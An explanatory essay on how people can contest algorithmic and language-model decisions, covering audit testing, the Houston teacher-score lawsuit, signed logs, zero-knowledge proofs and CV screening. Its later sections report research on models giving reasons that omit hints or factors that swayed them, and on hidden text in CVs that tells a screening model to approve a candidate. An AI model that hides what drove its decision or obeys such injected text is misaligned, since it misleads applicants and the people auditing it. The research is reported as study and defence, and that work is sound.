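To find out how often testers would come across a contradiction, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data. They treated four features as ones a lender might hide: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. They then swapped these details among 50 test applicants and left the rest of each file unchanged. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, and swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27%. At those rates, a tester needs about 107 pairs of files in the first case and 1,700 in the second to have a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.)

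An earlier version of the paper, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), adds that a company can block people who send too many queries. It also connects the number of contradictions to the severity of the discrimination. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of applicants from outside Ana's district and 60% of otherwise identical applicants from inside it. If everyone accepted from inside the district would also have been accepted from outside it, 20% of matched pairs contain a contradiction, and testing 21 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding one.

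Someone harmed by the hidden factor is much more likely to expose it than a random tester. Ana could expose the deduction with a single what-if query that changed only her district, provided the lender answered it with its real model. But a lender that invents reasons can also invent answers to hypothetical questions. Real decisions, such as the loan it gave Dora, are better evidence because the lender can't invent them. Similarly, a decision-maker could behave better with auditors than with the public.

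Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that people pool their observations, and mention researchers who set up 43 Uber accounts to study its surge pricing. They also call for cryptographic methods that would let a person verify a single explanation without finding someone like Dora.

### Scores that nobody could reproduce

Teachers in Houston, by contrast, couldn't check the score that counted against them. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated them partly with a statistical model owned by SAS, a software company. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

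Nine teachers and their union sued. (The twelve teachers mentioned earlier belonged to the union, whose president said the district had ended their contracts over low scores.) According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores and admitted that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having seen far more of the code than a teacher could.

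Correcting a mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying SAS to repeat the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. The court concluded that no teacher could be sure of her own score without the data behind all the others.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a public school to give a teacher it is dismissing reasons detailed enough for her to show any error. The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so they couldn't have them retested, and a description of the laboratory's methods didn't make up for that. Houston had likewise given its teachers an overview of the method and a list of their students, but nothing that would let them repeat the calculation.

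The court used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had followed its own method, with the right data and working software. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. They also did not win access to the code. The court said that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

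The court had only refused to throw out the due-process claim before trial, and it dismissed the teachers' other claims. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reproduces in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to fire teachers over such scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge the scores. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

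### Who should be able to repeat the calculation?

Ana could ask for a review of her original refusal without reproducing anything, because she knew that she had never missed a payment. A Houston teacher had no such fact to check her score against. If it came out at −2.01, just inside the lowest category, she could not have known from her own experience that it should have been −1.99. When a score is the main evidence against someone, the minimum disclosure must include enough information to reproduce it.

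The teacher could choose an expert to do the work under a duty of confidentiality, much as the air traffic controllers would have sent their samples to another laboratory. To do it herself, she would need a good deal of statistical training and the test results of children across the state, which she shouldn't have. It matters that she, or at least someone other than the district, chooses the expert.

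The Houston ruling wouldn't help Ana against a private lender, because the constitutional guarantee applies to public bodies. Repeating a calculation also catches only some mistakes. It would expose the secret deduction for her district, but not the false entry in her original file.

### Reruns and signed logs

The simplest way to verify a result without publishing the model is to have a court or regulator rerun the case in private. The lender hands over the model and Ana's record, and an official checks that the model produces the stated result from that record. For a formula with four weights, this takes a few minutes with a calculator.

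For a larger model, the lender has to keep the supporting software versions as well as the parameters, because a different version can change the result. If the model draws random numbers, the lender also has to save the random seed, or the answer may differ each time. An official can't tell from the rerun alone whether the lender has handed over the model it used for the original decision, since it could build a more acceptable one after the complaint arrives.

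A log can help with this. For each decision, the lender records the time, model version, data and result, then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If someone without the key alters an entry, the signature no longer matches. But the lender could use its key to sign a rewritten log, so it should send each entry to an outsider when it makes the decision. For instance, it could give Ana a signed copy of her entry with the refusal.

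### Committing to one model

The lender could also bind itself to a model without showing it to anyone, by using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) defines a commitment as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can later produce different contents that match it.

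Before it takes any applications, Ana's lender writes down its weights (2, −3, 4 and −15), its threshold of 50 and a long random number. It runs all of this through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. Without the random number, a rival could try small whole numbers as weights until one set gave the same code. If a judge later asks for the formula, the lender hands over the weights, threshold and random number, and the judge checks that they produce the published code, which they wouldn't if the lender had changed the threshold to 60.

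This works only if everyone sees the same code. A lender that sent each applicant a different code could still use a different model for each one, so it should publish the code in one place, such as a regulator's website.

### A proof for Ana's score

With a commitment alone, somebody still has to open the envelope. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender show that a statement about the contents is true without opening it. Yadav and colleagues list three properties that such a proof needs:

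- Completeness: an honest lender can always convince an honest checker.
- Soundness: a dishonest lender has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

For Ana's original refusal, the lender would prove this statement: "We know weights, a threshold and a random number that produce the published code, and under those weights an applicant with an income of 30, debts of 6, three years at the address and one missed payment scores below that threshold."

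The lender's software breaks the calculation into small steps, such as 2 × 30 = 60, and encodes them all in an equation between polynomials. The equation holds everywhere only if every step is right. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false step. The software mixes in random numbers so that the values it shares reveal nothing about the weights. Ana runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof, ideally one from a consumer organisation rather than the lender.

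Ana can then ask for the same proof for her record with no missed payments. If the lender proves that its committed formula accepts that record, she has strong evidence that the error changed the decision, without seeing any of the formula's weights. The lender should prove only "accepted" or "refused", because the proof doesn't hide what can be worked out from the answers, and five exact scores would be enough to work out the formula.

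The lender would also have trouble hiding the secret deduction for Ana's district. The statement lists the data that go into the calculation, so Ana would see the district if the lender included it. If the lender left it out, her corrected record would score 54, and the lender couldn't prove a refusal.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll proposed this combination of commitments and proofs in *Accountable Algorithms* so that an organisation could show it had followed its decision policy while keeping all or part of that policy secret. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs built from the same tools, which would let the public check that nobody had tampered with the record of decisions.

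*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations. The company commits to one model and proves that it used that model for both the decision and the explanation, which rules out the bouncer's trick of inventing a new model for each person. The explanations come from a version of LIME, which relies on randomly altered inputs, so a company could rerun it with new random numbers until it liked the result. *ExpProof* prevents this by combining a random number that the company commits to in advance with one from the customer.

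### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes far more computation than making the decision. *FairProof* and *ExpProof* use very small networks. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness measure for much larger networks. It calculates the measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the data, so it doesn't have to prove the model's output for each person. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports how long an existing system takes to prove that a language model produced a given output.

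| What the company proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness certificate for one applicant (*FairProof*) | Credit network with two hidden layers, such as 4 and 2 neurons | 1.17 minutes on average |
| A LIME explanation (*ExpProof*) | Networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| A fairness measure for the whole model (*FairZK*) | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
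| One output (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes |

The proofs differ in kind and the researchers used different machines, so the times don't show which method is fastest. Checking takes much less time, at most 0.12 seconds for the explanations from the small networks and 2.36 seconds for the language model's output.

This would be practical for a lender with a small network. Proving an explanation for each of 10,000 refusals, at 1.5 minutes apiece, would keep one server busy for about ten days. If only one in a hundred of the people refused asked for a proof, the proofs would take two and a half hours. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and checking samples where decisions arrive in a constant stream.

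*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster method. The company commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. But it also has to reveal the weights on that path, so people who collected enough of these proofs could piece together parts of the model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It instead proposes running the model in a secure enclave that certifies which model it ran. A rejected applicant or an appeal board could check that certification, but they would have to trust the hardware.

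Audits of a whole model can be affordable too. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the company commits to its training data and model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and then proves its answers to an auditor's questions. For a small film recommender, checking whether the system had pushed a film down its rankings cost $0.42 at a precision of 5 percentage points and $10.59 at 1 point. A summary of the demographics in a set of about 1,000 images cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it tested what would have happened with different training data or settings, which required proving the training twice. Outsiders learn the model's architecture, but not its weights or data.

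Proving how a company trained a large model is harder. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and takes far more computation than producing a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times.

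### A valid proof of a wrong refusal

The proof of Ana's original refusal would pass every check, because the lender had committed to a formula and that formula refuses someone with one missed payment. No calculation on the lender's computers can settle whether Ana actually missed a payment. A company could also train its model on data it had tampered with, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against this.

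A proof also can't make a selective explanation complete. If the lender committed to software that always left past payments out of its letters, it could still prove every letter correct. A more devious company could train its model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. *ExpProof* can't prevent this, because the explanation does come from the committed model.

A rule can also be unfair even when the lender calculates its result correctly. If the lender openly took 10 points from everyone in Ana's district, it could prove that it had made each deduction correctly. A proof of fairness depends on how its designers define fairness. The certificate in *FairProof* measures how far an applicant's other data can change before some combination of those data and a sensitive feature, such as sex, produces a different decision. A borderline applicant therefore gets a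 low value even from a model that ignores sex. An applicant far from the decision boundary can get a high value from a model that uses her district as a stand-in for ethnicity. The proof would confirm that the lender had calculated both values correctly.

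## Decisions made by language models

Ana's lender can prove its calculation because its formula always gives the same score for the same four numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. An employer can give it a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. An insurer can ask it about a claim, and a social network can ask it about a reported post. Because nobody has to choose features or set weights, these decisions are easy to automate and hard to contest.

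### What an applicant can no longer pin down

Someone who suspects Ana's lender of using an inadmissible factor can ask for its list of features. A language model has no such list, because anything in the text it reads may affect its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Some decisions depended on how formally an applicant wrote, or on whether a candidate spoke Spanish.

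A language model can also give different results for the same text. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models score 572 CVs seven times and drew up shortlists of five. An average run with GPT-6.1 Sol left off 18% of the candidates whose average score put them on a shortlist, and one with GPT-6 Luna left off 30%. Some of these omissions were due to ties at the cut-off. Two specialised "decision models", which return probabilities instead of writing text, were much steadier, at 2.9% and zero.

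Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but setting it to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers to the same prompt. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes patients' details from medical notes, explains that the causes are outside the user's control. The provider spreads requests over different machines, and tiny differences in arithmetic can change one word, which can alter everything after it.

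The provider may also replace the model. Software often requests the "latest" version without logging which version it used, as the main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did. An employer that did the same couldn't tell a rejected candidate which model had rejected her. Changing the model can change the decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models on matched CVs. The only one from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs.

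The order in which a model is shown CVs can affect which one it chooses. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to choose between a stronger and a weaker CV. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. A candidate may therefore lose because of the order of the CVs, which she never sees.

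### A rejected CV, run again

Suppose Fiona applies for a job as a payroll clerk. A language model rejects her, giving the reason that one year of experience with payroll software is too little. Her CV also lists her role as treasurer of a trade union branch, and she suspects that this counted against her. The employer has kept the CV, the instructions and the model version, so an auditor can rerun the decision with one detail changed.

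A single rerun would prove little. If the model invites Fiona in 30% of runs on her unchanged CV, then replacing "trade union branch" with "sports club" has a 30% chance of producing an invitation even if the change makes no difference. The auditor therefore runs each version 100 times:

| CV given to the model | Invitations in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 30 |
| One comma removed | 31 |
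| Three years of payroll software instead of one | 34 |
| Treasurer of a sports club instead of a union branch | 62 |
| Both of the last two changes | 64 |

The test includes the comma because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that removing one can change a language model's output, so the auditor needs to know how much effect a meaningless edit has. Here it has almost none. Replacing the union raises the invitation rate by 32 points, with a margin of error of about 13. The extra experience raises it by 4 points, which could easily be chance. The last row rules out the possibility that experience mattered but couldn't help Fiona while the union branch was enough to get her rejected.

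*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. Fiona's letter is incomplete and, judging by 100 runs, also unsound. That is more than enough for her to demand a review, but she can't show that she would otherwise have got an interview, because the model still rejects the sports club treasurer in 38 of 100 runs.

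The employer might try to remove luck by running every CV 21 times and following the majority. Fiona would then get an invitation about 3% of the time, and the same candidate with a sports club on her CV instead of the union branch would get one about 87% of the time. The decisions would be more consistent, but listing the union branch would lower her chance of an invitation far more than before.

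Real effects are usually smaller than in this example and hard to distinguish from random variation. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a demographic detail or a name to CVs in GPT-6 Luna's top five, between 24.5% and 50% of them dropped out, depending on the detail, but about 30% drop out even when nothing is changed. To measure a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points in one person's case, an auditor would need well over a thousand runs of each version. An effect that is small on average can still be large for borderline candidates, who are the most likely to complain.

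### Do the stated reasons match?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. If the trace reliably recorded what influenced the answer, Fiona could read it to find out. Researchers have tested this since 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

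In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a larger test, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

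Young repeated the test on twelve models with public parameters, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in 28.6% of the final answers. A rejected candidate normally receives something based on the final answer rather than the reasoning trace. The percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

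Newer models still don't always disclose what influenced their answers. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could already answer. All eleven chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it. After subtracting how often they chose that answer without a hint, they followed the hint without mentioning it in 3% to 38% of cases, with GPT-5.5 the highest. When understanding the hint required a calculation, most models either ignored the hint or disclosed it. This is less reassuring for hiring than for complicated misbehaviour that needs visible working, because a model can notice a name or a trade union without any calculation.

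A model's recorded reasoning may not show how a CV influenced its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. All fifteen recorded it less often when the clue came from a retrieved document than from the user's own message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. CVs often reach a model as documents, and they tend to hint at age or religion without stating either.

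The closest evidence to Fiona's case comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who altered loan applications and CVs directly. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One response treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too serious to overlook, while the other found that good credit outweighed it. Neither gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A language model can therefore give inconsistent reasons that hide a factor in its decisions without anyone at the bank intending it.

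Disclosure could also get worse. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that models mention simple hints partly out of habits formed in training, which developers could undo by penalising reasoning that looks bad. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning and will publish tests of how well that reasoning reveals their behaviour. These tests can help an employer choose a model, but they can't establish why a particular candidate failed.

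### Can a generated letter count as the reasons?

Suppose Ana's lender replaced its formula with a language model and sent her whatever reasons the model wrote. American rules require the reasons to be factors the lender's system actually scored, and the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Nobody could tell from the letter whether it met these standards.

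In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested such lists of reasons at the bank BNY. Eight models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three facts about each client that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the choice of adviser changed. In 57.6% of responses, a fact the model hadn't named had more influence than at least one of the three it had named. An American lender is not allowed to leave out a principal reason, so sending out lists like these untested would be a considerable legal risk.

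A lender that uses a language model can test the model's explanation of a decision by running the same application 100 times with one fact changed, so it has less excuse for relying on an untested explanation than it would with a loan officer. The lender could object that courts accept loan officers' explanations even though officers also misjudge their own motives. But a court can question an officer, and it has no way to make her decide the same application 100 times with one fact changed.

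A true reason for a refusal may not be enough to contest it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), 20 language models explained refusals under fixed rules, including American rules on food assistance and public housing. One family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them from housing. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family proved that the assets figure was wrong, they would still be refused because of the home, which they had never had a chance to dispute. Among explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for a refusal that had several, 37% named nothing the person could change to get accepted. The strongest models did much better, and asking for every applicable rule helped most of the weaker ones. When the rules are explicit, ordinary software can list every rule that applies, and the language model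 only has to put the list into plain words.

An employer can borrow part of this solution by restricting the model to fixed questions. The employer could ask whether the CV shows two years of payroll experience, require the model to quote the relevant line, and apply a published rule to the answers. Fiona would then have something like Ana's file, with entries she could correct. The answers could still be wrong. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs, one model correctly reported them missing only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 87% of the time. A candidate's name might also influence the answers. But a wrong answer to a specific question is much easier to dispute than a general impression.

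### What the employer should keep

Fiona's auditor could only run the test because the employer had kept the right things. A minimum record for a language-model decision would contain:

1. The exact instructions and every document the model received, in order, including any CVs it compared with hers.
2. The model's name, its dated version and its settings.
3. The full output, with a score if the model gave one.
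4. Any change a person made to the result, with that person's name and reasons.
5. Results from repeated runs on the original and on altered inputs.

The first item may contain other candidates' personal data. An employer can avoid this, and the effect of the order of the CVs, by having the model score each CV separately. The score in the third item matters because a yes or no alone can hide a change. In one test by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications lowered a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version.

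Roy and colleagues propose a similar "assessment record" containing the output, the stated reasons, the screening rules and who had permission to override them. They want it to separate findings from exceptions. If a manager waives the payroll requirement for another candidate, the record should show a waiver, so that Fiona doesn't think the other candidate was found to have payroll experience.

Running 500 tests for every rejected candidate would be wasteful. The employer could store the first four items for everyone and run the tests for the fifth only when someone complains. Once the provider withdraws that version of the model, though, a rerun would test a different model. Employers therefore need either a complaint deadline that falls before the withdrawal or a contract that keeps the version available.

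American lawsuits show what happens without such records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse a maker of hiring software of discrimination, and a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims, as reported by Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court in November to break up that group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them. It also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", since each employer switches the tools on and configures them. Whatever the merits, an applicant can't answer either argument from a rejection email. The second and fourth items in the record would show whether a model had assessed her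 and what the employer did with the result. (The Eightfold suit raises the related question of whether applicants may see such assessments at all.)

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer in March 2026 to hand over documents on how its nH Predict tool works, what the tool's developers wanted it to achieve, whether they meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. nH Predict is a prediction tool in use since 2019, not a modern language model. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used it to deny care after hospital stays, although its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions. The insurer did not have to disclose the data, rules and source code, which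 the court considered irrelevant to a claim about a broken promise.

That division makes sense for this dispute because the source code can't show whether a physician made the decision, while a record of human changes in each case could help to show it. UnitedHealth instead had to collect tens of thousands of documents spanning nearly a decade and got an extra month to do so, according to Hilton in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Many of those documents concern company policy and wouldn't appear in a patient's case record. Still, recording who made each decision at the time takes less work than reconstructing it years later.

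### What providers stand to lose

Competitors can also copy a language model by training their own on its outputs. Full reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer, so a provider has good reason not to release them in bulk.

A case record would give a competitor very little varied material. A competitor that gathered one trace from each of 10,000 rejected candidates would have 10,000 discussions of whether someone should be a payroll clerk. It could get more variety by paying to use the model. The results of the altered runs needn't include traces, since Fiona's table consists of five counts. Withholding her original trace would make hidden influences harder to find, because traces mention them more often than final answers do, but a court or an auditor could read it in confidence.

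A candidate who knows the employer's instructions to the model could write a CV to suit them, or hide text in it that tells the model to approve her. Employers partly want candidates to tailor their CVs, which is why they publish job requirements, and they can check claims about experience with references. Hidden text is a real weakness, but keeping the instructions secret is a poor defence against it. Roy and colleagues found that hidden requests in CVs succeeded about 96% of the time in the worst case. Clearly separating the CV from the instructions, and telling the model who may change the rules, could reduce this to below 6%.

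Some instructions must also be disclosed because of their content. If Fiona's employer had told the model to avoid "people likely to cause trouble with management", that instruction would explain her rejection better than rerunning the model 500 times.
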